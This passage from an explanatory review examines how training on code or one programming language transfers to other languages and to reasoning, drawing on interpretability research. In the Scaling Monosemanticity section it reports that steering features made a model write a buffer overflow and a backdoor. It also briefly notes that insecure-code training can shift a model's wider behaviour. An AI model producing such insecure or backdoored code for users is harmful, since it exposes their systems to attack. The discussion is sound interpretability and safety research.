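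The second task was validation, which means judging whether a person's attempted solution to a problem is correct. Transfer has more practical value here because a model can practise writing PHP on problems described in English, but to practise judging PHP it needs PHP programs already marked right or wrong, which are scarce. The test set had 19,996 Python programs and only 992 in PHP. Wu and colleagues trained on 6,400 submissions and measured the share of correct judgements on balanced sets of right and wrong programs. The matched model again transferred best overall.

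These experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that does not reason at length before answering, and it solved only about an eighth of the Python problems. The best evidence at greater scale concerns pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs. In one set, they trained models on 64 billion tokens of one language and then either repeated those tokens or added the same amount of a second language. Adding a second language worked better for six of the seven languages. The largest gain was for Java, where adding C#, a similar language, lowered the prediction error by about 20%. Python was the exception, and adding any language except Java made the model slightly worse at predicting it. Adding Python nevertheless helped most of the languages that did not help Python.

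In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens that included Python programs and their equivalents in six languages. They either shuffled all the programs or put each Python program next to its translation. Pairing the programs improved translation, even between languages such as Java and Go that never appeared side by side. This supports Wu and colleagues' explanation, because only the arrangement of the programs differed.

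The results for writing new programs are less encouraging. The 7-billion-parameter model's average score across five languages rose from 32.5% to 33.8%, but only because Java rose from 14.6% to 32.3%. Python fell from 34.2% to 26.2% and C# from 37.3% to 32.9%. Matched programs therefore reliably help a model translate but do not make it better at programming in every language.

### What programming languages share inside a model

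Wu and colleagues also checked whether matched training had changed the model's representations. They took 312 programs that had not appeared in fine-tuning, each in Go, PHP and Ruby versions, and recorded the model's activity as it read them. For each program and layer of the network, they averaged this activity into a single list of numbers, $\mathbf{r}$. The usual measure of similarity between two such lists is the cosine of the angle between them, but a model might represent all code alike, which would make every pair look similar. The researchers therefore subtracted the similarity of programs that do different things:

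$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{Go}}, \mathbf{r}_i^{\text{PHP}}) - \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{j \neq i}\left[\cos(\mathbf{r}_i^{\text{Go}}, \mathbf{r}_j^{\text{PHP}})\right]$$

The first term compares program $i$ with its translation, and the second is its average similarity to other programs. Equivalent programs were closest in the matched model, followed by the unmatched model and then the single-language model. The differences were largest in the middle layers. A second measure, how often a program's nearest neighbour was its own translation, gave the same order.

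The order is also the same as for transfer, but the experiment does not establish that closer representations caused the better transfer. Wu and colleagues chose the training data and held most other things equal, so they can say that the data caused both changes. They never altered the representations independently of the data, though, and the correlation rests on three kinds of training mix. Matched programs might improve transfer in some other way and bring the representations together as a side effect. To settle this, researchers would have to separate the representations in a model trained on matched programs and see whether transfer disappeared.

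Earlier work did alter representations, though for a different purpose. *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings* (Utpala, Gu and Chen, 2023) treats a model's representation of a program as the sum of two parts, one that depends on the programming language and one on what the program does. The simplest way to estimate the first part is to average the representations of many programs in one language, so that their different purposes roughly cancel out. Subtracting this average from a program's representation leaves an estimate of the second part. Utpala and colleagues tried this and two more elaborate methods on five small code models. Afterwards, a simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the programming language fell by at least 70%.

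They then gave the models a program and had them search a collection for its equivalent in another language. The score is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. CodeT5+ scored 89.5 when the collection contained only programs in the target language. When the collection contained several languages, including the query's, the score fell to 29.9 because the model ranked unrelated programs in the query's language above the real equivalent. Removing the language-specific part of the representations with the best method raised the score to 41.7. The models had represented what the programs do, but their representations varied more with the language. None of the methods helped UniXcoder, whose original training had already aligned its representations of different languages.

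But finding equivalents is much easier than writing programs, and the information that a search can extract may not be what a model uses when it writes. Yin and colleagues tested this by switching off neurons while models wrote code. They looked for neurons that were both active and influential in one language, and found 315 for Go in Llama-3.1-8B, about one in 4,000. Without them, the share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, while Python fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Switching off 315 random neurons barely affected Go. They also found about 12,000 neurons that were important in all five languages they studied. Without these, the model solved no problems in any language, whereas without the same number of random neurons it still solved 8% to 21%, depending on the language.

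Llama therefore relies on some neurons mainly for one language and on others for all of them. The evidence for specialised neurons is strongest for Go, since removing the Go neurons severely lowered Llama's Go scores but barely changed its Java and Python scores. But removing the Python neurons lowered the scores in all four other languages by more than a fifth. The shared neurons might be necessary for producing any text, in which case we could learn little about programming from their importance.

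How much the languages share depends on the model. Switching off Llama's Python neurons cut its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, but the same procedure hardly affected JavaScript in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a larger code model. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) found that two other code models each used some of the same neurons for equivalent constructs, such as loops, in Python and Rust. The overlap was nearly twice as large in one model as in the other. Transfer that a developer has measured in one model may therefore not occur in another.

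Shared representations also do not ensure that training in one programming language will improve a model's skill in others. Yin and colleagues found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that were important to every language they tested, yet when Wu and colleagues trained the same base model in one language, the others benefited little. Reinforcement learning can change the parts of a network that several languages use, the parts that only one uses, or both. When a model has mostly learned to correct its syntax in one language, there is little reason to expect the improvement to carry over to a language with different syntax.

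## Does training on code improve reasoning in ordinary language?

Many researchers have come to think that training on code helps a model reason in English, even though practice in one programming language often does little for another. If they are right, developers who add code to make a model better at programming also improve skills they weren't aiming for, and anyone trying to foresee what a model can do has to look beyond the tasks in its training plan.

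Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) made an early case that training on code improves reasoning, in a post published within two weeks of ChatGPT's release. They tried to trace the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models to stages of their training, and suggested that code was at least partly responsible for the models' step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's newer models had seen more code and reasoned better than the older ones, but OpenAI had also made other changes and published few details. It was even unclear which model OpenAI had started from. *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, a summary of the post, adds that OpenAI very probably did not build its code model on the original GPT-3.

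Comparisons of open models have a similar weakness. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out that Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code, so the two models differ in the amount of training as well as the kind. They found the same problem in an early experiment by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), who compared versions of a model called PanGu in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* and concluded that code helped with logical, legal and scientific reasoning. But the version with code had trained on about 42 billion tokens and the version without it on about 26.5 billion, so extra data of any kind might have produced the improvement.

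### Pretraining with and without code

Experiments that control the amount of data have found modest gains in reasoning, along with losses elsewhere. In the largest, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, pretrained 64 models at Cohere, a company that develops language models. They tested reasoning with 11 sets of tasks in ordinary language, such as completing a sentence or working out what a pronoun refers to. The main comparison used models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens:

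| Training data | Reasoning score, relative to text only |
|---|---|
| Text only | – |
| Half code, half text throughout | +3.2% |
| Half code, half text, then 90% text | +8.2% |
| Only code, then 90% text | +8.8% |

These are relative gains, so 8.8% would take a score of 50% to about 54%. That is a small improvement, but the last model achieved it after training on less than half as much ordinary text as the first. Models also did better when their training ended with text.

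World knowledge, which the researchers tested with trivia questions, depends more on text. The model that began with an even mix of text and code and finished on text scored 4.1% higher than the text-only model. It also beat the model that began with only code, but the paper gives conflicting figures for that gap. One comparison gives 21%, while two others imply about 4%.

Aryabumi and colleagues then varied the share of code in a single training stage of 200 billion tokens. Reasoning was best with 25% code, 3.4% above the text-only model, and stayed at a similar level until code reached about 75%. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% below the text-only model on reasoning. Knowledge scores fell by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75%. Models trained without code scored zero at programming, much as GPT-3's relative did on HumanEval.

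The quality of the code also mattered. Reasoning improved by 9% when the researchers replaced a tenth of the code in a code-only model's training with formally verified programming problems written by another model. A final stage of pretraining on selected data improved reasoning by 3.6% when the data included code, but did not improve it without code.

Petty and colleagues looked at narrower skills. They trained models of 374 million parameters, five for each mix of data, using two setups. In the first, code replaced text while the total stayed at 132 billion tokens. In the second, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained text-only models on the larger totals to check whether extra text would have done as well.

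Code helped most when the answer had a formal structure. One task turns a sentence such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into an expression like this:

$$\text{eat}(\text{agent}=\text{hedgehog},\ \text{theme}=\text{cake}(\text{on}=\text{bed}))$$

The hard cases put a familiar phrase in a new position, for example attaching "on the bed" to the hedgehog when the training examples had attached such phrases only to grammatical objects. When the researchers added code to a fixed amount of text, the trend line implied a gain of about eight points for a model with equal amounts of each. Petty and colleagues checked whether the models had simply learned from code to balance their brackets, and found that code had little effect on this. Arithmetic improved too. When code replaced text instead of being added to it, arithmetic was best at 40% to 50% code.

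Models trained on more code were worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, spotting the meaning that related words share, and judging whether an indirect reply meant yes or no. They also did worse on general knowledge. These losses appeared even when the amount of English stayed the same, so training on less English cannot explain all of them.

Petty and colleagues conclude that code tends to improve performance across BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, but the statistical tests they describe in most detail support a weaker claim. Code made the effects vary more between tasks, and the tasks that gained most gained more than chance would explain, but the average did not change significantly. Many of these tasks may also have been too hard for such small models.

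An average reasoning score can also hide opposite effects on different tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares billion-parameter models trained with 25%, 35% and 45% code. Models trained with more code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on a test of social situations (0.51). With only three proportions of code, even strong correlations can arise by chance, so these results are at most a hint about which kinds of common sense code affects.

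### Following objects from box to box

The most specific claim about code concerns entity tracking, which means following how things change in the course of a text. A reader of a recipe does this to know what is in the bowl. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested it by describing the contents of seven boxes, then a series of changes, and asking what each box held at the end. This is one of their examples:

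| Box | At the start | Changes | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | remove the car, put in the plane | plane |
| 1 | cross | none | cross |
| 2 | bag, machine | the map arrives from Box 6 | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | remove both, put in the coat | coat |
| 4 | bill | remove the bill | nothing |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | none | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | the map goes to Box 2 | bottle |

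A model can get Boxes 1 and 5 right by copying the original description, so the researchers scored boxes separately by how many changes affected them. Earlier work had found that GPT-3.5 could do the task and GPT-3 apparently could not, which led to the guess that training on code was the cause. The guess is reasonable because a program repeatedly changes the values of its variables, and a model must track those values to write correct code.

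Kim and colleagues compared open models with versions that had received extra training on code. The code versions were clearly better for Llama 2 at 13 and 70 billion parameters and for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but little better for the smallest Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. On boxes whose contents had changed, neither version of the smallest Llama 2 beat guessing among the objects mentioned with each box. Code seems to have helped mainly when the model was large enough or the extra training long enough. DeepSeek's model had two trillion tokens of extra training, and Code Llama had 500 billion.

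Extra training on mathematics helped much less. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama got 45.5% of the changed boxes right, and a version with further training on mathematics got 47.9%. Fine-tuning the original 7-billion-parameter Llama on arithmetic raised its score from 4.3% to 5.9%, which was still no better than guessing. A Mistral model usually got worse after fine-tuning on mathematics problems.

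These results don't show that code teaches tracking and mathematics doesn't. The Mistral model's mathematics data was about a hundredth the size of Code Llama's code data, and the models with plenty of mathematics had already trained on code. None of the comparison models received an equal amount of extra ordinary text. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the first two problems, and Petty and colleagues raised the third about such pairs of models in general. The results support the conjecture about code, but less firmly than an experiment that controlled the data would.

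If training on one subject improves entity tracking, it might build a new mechanism or improve one the model already has. Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, investigated this with a simpler version of the boxes task, on which models fine-tuned on mathematics did substantially better. They looked for the circuit, the small set of connected parts inside the network that accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. The original model and its fine-tuned versions used largely the same circuit, which tracked the position of the correct object in the text.

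The researchers ran the circuit they had identified in the original model with the fine-tuned models' parameters, and it did better than the whole original model. Most of the gain came from handling positional information more accurately. So fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism, as the shared-representation hypothesis would predict. However, the arithmetic model gained only 1.5 points on Kim and colleagues' harder task, so an improved circuit for a simple version of a skill may not be enough for the full skill.

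### Which properties of code help

Code differs from prose in many ways, including its layout, strict vocabulary and division into small steps. To find out which of these differences matter for reasoning, Waheed, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned models from five families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on altered versions of the same 120,000 programming answers (*On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, 2025). They removed the spaces, replaced variable names with meaningless labels, or swapped the comments for unrelated ones. They also had another model rewrite the programs as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), flowcharts or numbered steps in English.

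Across 3,331 experiments, damaging the code's structure did more harm than damaging its meaning, especially for mathematics and programming. Pseudocode and flowcharts could be as useful as real code, and code with misleading comments remained competitive if it looked regular. Python was best for tasks in ordinary language, while Java and Rust were better for mathematics.

These results suggest that a model can benefit from orderly, step-by-step text whether or not a computer could run it. If so, code is valuable mostly because it is the largest supply of such text. But the models had all finished pretraining, which presumably included a lot of real code. The altered programs may have reactivated skills that the models first needed real code to learn.

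### Reinforcement learning on code and mathematics

Reinforcement learning has less consistent effects on other subjects. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step and trained three copies on 40,000 problems each. One copy was trained on mathematics, one on programming and one on other subjects. The programming copy became better at programming but significantly worse at questions that depend on knowledge, in subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The mathematics copy also improved at programming and got worse at the knowledge questions. Its scores rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points outside it. When the researchers repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model, scores outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, so such losses are not inevitable.

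The effect of training on code also depends on the starting model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) used 12,000 programming problems to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one straight from pretraining and one that could already follow instructions. The version straight from pretraining got worse at other kinds of reasoning. Its score fell from 56.4% to 50.8% on a standard set of mathematics problems and from 17.9% to 13.9% on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The instruction-following version improved from 69.0% to 72.0% on the mathematics problems and from 10.1% to 17.6% on the puzzles.

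Li and colleagues found that the first model had picked up rigid habits from the programming data and often gave its answers in a form that the scoring software could not read. Format probably explains another of their results. After training on mathematics, the same base model rose from 70% to 82% on HumanEval but fell from 65% to 39% on the basic Python problems that Google researchers introduced in 2021. Its knowledge of Python is unlikely to have improved and worsened at the same time.

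Findings also differ on whether practice in programming helps with mathematics. Hu and colleagues found that transfer from mathematics to programming was more reliable than the reverse. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for models that learn to choose the best of several candidate answers. A gain in mathematics is weak evidence that programming was the cause, because many kinds of training produce one. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), models trained on games improved at algebra by 21.8%, although they had learned the games poorly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that performance in mathematics, programming and science improved readily with practice in other subjects, while improvement on logic puzzles and questions about tables mostly required practice on those same tasks. It also cites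 work in which even spurious rewards improved performance in mathematics. The likely reason is that models learn a lot of mathematics in pretraining, and almost any practice at answering problems helps them use it.

The largest reported gains come from training on mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics alone. Reinforcement learning raised its score on hard science questions from 42.6% to 57.7% and its programming score from 29.7% to 40.6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems also raised the science score, but reduced the share of instructions the model followed correctly from 69% to 42%.

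Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's representations, which reinforcement learning disturbed less. Their measurements only partly support this. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift in representations was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after one form of fine-tuning, yet the average score on those tasks rose for the model trained with reinforcement learning and fell by more than half for the fine-tuned one. The amount of change in a model's representations is evidently not a measure of how much the model has forgotten.

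Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same collection of 48,000 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. They also trained a copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the mix. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma, mathematics |
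|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Hard science questions | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Using tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

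Adding the programming problems improved Qwen's mathematics, science and planning, even though they reduced its practice in mathematics because the number of training steps was fixed. This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning on code can improve other kinds of reasoning, but it comes from one model, whose instruction-following and tool use declined further. Training on the same mathematics problems had opposite effects on Qwen and Gemma in science, planning and tool use.

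Some of the gains are partly due to how the models were tested. Qwen's initial score of 11.8% on questions about a passage is implausibly low for a model of its size, so it probably wasn't answering in the expected form. On the planning test, Huan and colleagues recorded a starting score of 10.7% for the same base model that Cheng and colleagues scored at 54.3%. Both groups measured about 65% after training, so the apparent gain was 55 points for Huan and colleagues and 12 for Cheng and colleagues.

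Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation for why the same training can help one task and harm another. They propose that a model first selects a strategy, such as working through every case or simplifying the problem algebraically, and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that succeeded in training more likely. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favours for a new question, $\mathcal{M}$ the ones that would actually work on it, and $\pi_0$ the model's original probabilities. In an idealised version of their theory, the chance of selecting a strategy that works after training is

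$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(\mathcal{M}) = \frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

Suppose a model chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training then favours A and B so strongly that the model stops choosing C. If only A works on the new question, the chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

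To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each, before and after the mathematics training. The average number of strategies it used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory suggests. However, about an eighth of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may have been rare before training, or they may have been new, which the theory does not allow for.

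In this theory, the more similarly the model represents two questions, the more a preference carries over from one to the other. Shared representations therefore determine which other tasks the training will affect. To know whether those tasks would improve or get worse, a developer would also need to know which strategies they require.

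## What code and ordinary language share inside a model

A short formula shows why two tasks that share a representation may help each other, harm each other or do neither. During training, a program measures how wrong the model is on a task, called the loss, and calculates for each parameter how quickly the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

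Suppose developers train a model on task A and want to know what will happen to task B. Let $\theta$ be the parameters, $L_A$ and $L_B$ the losses on the two tasks, $\nabla L_A$ and $\nabla L_B$ their gradients, and $\eta$ the size of the step. One small step of training on A changes the loss on B by

$$L_B(\theta - \eta \nabla L_A) - L_B(\theta) \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. The formula holds because the step moves each parameter by $-\eta$ times its rate for A, and each movement changes the loss on B at that parameter's rate for B. When moving the parameters in broadly the same direction would help both tasks, the inner product is positive and practice at A improves B.

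### Three kinds of transfer in a tiny model

A simple model could check texts for faults using only two features. Feature 1 is active when something may not fit in the available space, and feature 2 is active when a word is misspelt. The model's score is the weighted sum of the features, $s = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2$. The correct score, $t$, is 1 for a faulty text and −1 for a sound one, and the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s-t)^2$. Both weights start at zero, so the model initially scores every text 0.

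Task A is to recognise a fault in a C program that copies a long text into too small a space in memory. Feature 1 has the value 1, feature 2 has the value 0, and the gradient is (−1, 0). A training step of size 0.1 therefore raises $w_1$ from 0 to 0.1 and leaves $w_2$ alone. This is what happens to three other tasks:

| Task B | Features | Right score | Gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in loss | Actual change |
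|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that 15 people won't fit on a 12-seat bus | (0.5, 0) | 1 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.5 | −0.05 | −0.049 |
| Notice a misspelt word in a letter | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept a Python program that adds items to a list, which Python enlarges automatically | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 | +0.1 | +0.105 |

The model gets better at the bus problem although nobody trained it on buses, so this is a very small example of an untargeted skill. It gets worse at the Python program because the feature that correctly indicates a fault in C wrongly indicates one there. To do both tasks well, it would need another feature to tell the two languages apart.

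For this model, the inner product splits into three factors:

$$\nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B = (s_A - t_A)(s_B - t_B)(\mathbf{f}_A \cdot \mathbf{f}_B)$$

The last factor measures how much the tasks' features overlap. With no overlap, there is no transfer. The first two factors are the model's errors on the two tasks, and they determine whether sharing helps or harms. If the model already gets B exactly right, a small step on A has almost no effect on B, however much the features overlap.

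Real training takes many steps, which also change the features, so a developer can't predict the result by applying the formula once at the start. A positive inner product also doesn't prove that two tasks share a concept. The tasks may only require answers in the same format, which accounted for several of the apparent gains from training on code and mathematics. To find out what the tasks share, researchers have to look inside the model.

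### Features for faulty and insecure code

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, did this with Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. They trained a second, much simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a sum of features:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activity halfway through the model, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that represents feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active that feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. The training penalised inaccurate copies of $\mathbf{x}$ and the use of many features at once. The largest of the three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but on average fewer than 300 were active per token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, so up to 35%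 may lie outside these features.

One feature seemed to respond to errors in code. When researchers gave the model a Python function for adding two numbers, with one variable name misspelled as "rihgt", the feature became active at the mistake. It also responded to the same mistake in C and in Scheme, an older language with very different syntax. It did not respond to "rihgt" in walking directions written in English, so it was not a general detector of typing errors. It also responded to dividing by zero, adding a piece of text to a number, and trying to repeat a message −1 times.

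These results are only observational. A feature can be active whenever code contains an error without affecting what the model does next. To support a causal claim, researchers have to change the feature while keeping the input the same, and see whether the output changes as their interpretation predicts.

When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to three times its highest observed value, the model invented an error message for a program that had no error. When they forced it to a large negative value, the model gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its fault. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the program correctly, although this result depended on the details of the prompt.

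The researchers found a second causal example in a feature for addition. It was active for a function that added two numbers and for one that only called such a function, but not for one that multiplied. When the researchers forced the feature on, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. Forcing a feature far above its normal range can show that it is able to affect the output, but not that it normally does. Other evidence suggests that this one does, since it was among the ten features that contributed most when the model worked through an ordinary program involving addition.

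The researchers found a feature for insecure code by comparing which features were active on secure and vulnerable programs. It responded to security vulnerabilities and also to pictures of people getting past security measures, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they raised the feature to five times its maximum activation, the model wrote a C program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text and then copied the text there. This is a buffer overflow, a common vulnerability. Without the change, the model reserved enough space. Another feature, for backdoors (hidden ways into a system), responded to pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When the researchers forced this feature on, the model wrote a backdoor.

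The same feature can therefore play a role in both reading and writing insecure code, so training a model to find and repair vulnerabilities could plausibly also make it better at exploiting them. Templeton and colleagues did not test this. They changed features in a finished model, rather than training it to repair code and checking whether the feature, or any skill at attack, became stronger. They also cautioned against judging how dangerous a model is from the existence of such features. A model could represent "vulnerability" well and still be unable to find one in a large program. Some features represent personas rather than technical concepts, and these become important when training on insecure code affects a model's behaviour elsewhere.

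*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues' best-known feature is named for the Golden Gate Bridge, but most of the time it is active, the text is not about the bridge. Their own measurements also showed that the name fits less well when the feature is weakly active, though it fits the strongest activations very well, and those have the most influence on the model. The insecure-code feature may likewise represent something broader than insecure code, such as getting past a barrier, which would fit its response to the pictures.

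Features can also be shared across human languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was, on average, the most active one in the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. This was only an observation, but in 2025 Anthropic researchers ran an experiment on a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, and replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give synonyms instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. That comparison was observational and involved only two models, but if the pattern is general, larger models should transfer skills more readily.

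### English words in the middle of a program

A feature for errors in Python, C and Scheme shows what programming languages share with one another. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines what they share with English. It compares how models represent the same content in different forms, including text in several languages, sums, programs, pictures and sounds. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that one region of the human brain combines meanings from sight, hearing and the other senses. The paper's hypothesis is that a model's early layers convert each kind of input into a common representation, the middle layers work with it, and the final layers convert the result into the form the output requires. The alternative is that the model represents each kind of input separately.

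The researchers used a technique called the logit lens. A language model's last step turns the activity in its final layer into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this step to a middle layer to show which token the activity there most resembles. When Llama-3, a model trained mainly on English, processed Chinese text, the activity in its middle layers was closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word. It became closer to the Chinese word only in the last layers.

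Llama-2 showed a similar pattern with Python programs. In a list such as [1.0, 2.0, 3.0], the token after a comma is usually another value, but a person listing things in English might say "and". At 6,923 such commas, the model's middle layers were closer to "and" than to the token that came next. The words "or" and "not" scored lower, so the layers were not just close to any common English word. Another test covered 540 inputs to functions, such as the start and end that Python's "range" function can take to produce a sequence of numbers. Before the model wrote the value, its earlier and middle layers were closer to the word that described the value's role, such as "end".

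These findings were observational, so Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model's representations of "start" and "end" affect the code it writes. They took 159 places where a program gave "range" only an end value, and added the difference between the two representations to the model's activity at the opening bracket. If the model uses these meanings to write code, it should now add a start value, writing "range(0, end)" instead of "range(end)". With the strongest intervention, it did so in up to 67% of cases.

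The researchers had even more success with arithmetic. Llama would normally complete "4=1+" with 3. When they shifted its activity from "three" towards "two", it wrote 2 and then added "+1" to make the sum correct. At the best setting, this happened in more than 90% of 846 sums. The rest of the answer took the change into account, so the model had done more than print a different digit. Using English words for "good" and "bad" to shift its activity also changed the tone of its Spanish and Chinese text, about as well as using words in those languages did.

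These experiments are good evidence that models use some of the same representations for English and code. However, "start" and "end" are also common names inside programs, so the intervention may have worked through what the model learned from code. The experiments also showed sharing only at the level of a single step in a program. Wu and colleagues wanted to compare whole functions with their English descriptions, as they had compared Chinese sentences with translations, but found the correspondence too loose to show up as similar representations. A skill such as finding a vulnerability depends on many steps, and a model may represent the method for the whole task quite differently from its description in English.

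In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens on two Llama models while the models translated programs between seven languages. English words appeared in the later half of the layers, along with keywords from programming languages that were not part of the task. When CodeLlama translated Java to Rust, for instance, "until" and "interval" appeared in its middle layers at a point where the Rust program needed two dots to mark a range of numbers. Keywords such as "if" and "return" are also English words, so it is hard to tell whether a model is translating by way of English or a mixture of programming languages.

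To get causal evidence, Kargaran and colleagues selected about 400 neurons for each of 11 programming languages and English, choosing neurons that were active mainly for that language. They set each group's activity to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in every language. For C# and Java, they had trouble finding neurons whose removal did not also worsen predictions in other programming languages, so these two evidently depend on many of the same neurons as the others.

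Removing the neurons most specific to English, however, did little damage to code. This is the reverse of what researchers had found for human languages, where it is difficult to remove neurons for English without affecting other languages. The result suggests that the model relies less on English when it reads code than when it reads French, and that developers shouldn't expect every improvement in a model's English to improve its programming. It is still consistent with the semantic hub hypothesis, because a search for English-specific neurons will miss those that English and code both use.

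The English words that Wu and colleagues found in programs appeared mostly in the middle layers, where Yin and colleagues also located what they call concept layers in code models. But Kargaran and colleagues found that the match between a program's representation and those of its equivalents in other programming languages became more reliable through most of the network and peaked shortly before the final layer. Most of this work used small Llama models, so the pattern may differ in others.

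### One concept in several tasks, or several concepts in one neuron

Two tasks may also interfere because they use the same neuron for different things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons. This was partly why Templeton and colleagues studied features instead of neurons. In their random samples, neurons were harder to interpret than features and often responded in several unrelated contexts.

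If neurons generally mixed unrelated concepts in this way, training a model on one task could change how it does another that has nothing in common with the first. Nobody could predict this by thinking about the tasks, because it would depend on which concepts happened to share a neuron. But if two tasks use the same neuron because both need the same concept, a careful developer has some chance of expecting that training on one will affect the other.

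In work for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that activates in two unrelated kinds of prompts, those about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and those about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

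A month earlier, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the evidence for superposition had largely been misread. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activity count separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested a newer Qwen model and found that most neurons had a single dominant role but some mixed unrelated roles.

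Even if each neuron is easy to understand, a skill may use many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, measured how many neurons 23 models needed on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. The neuron studies make accidental interference a less likely explanation for transfer, but they don't make it easy to trace a complicated skill, such as hacking, through a large model.

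### Three rival explanations

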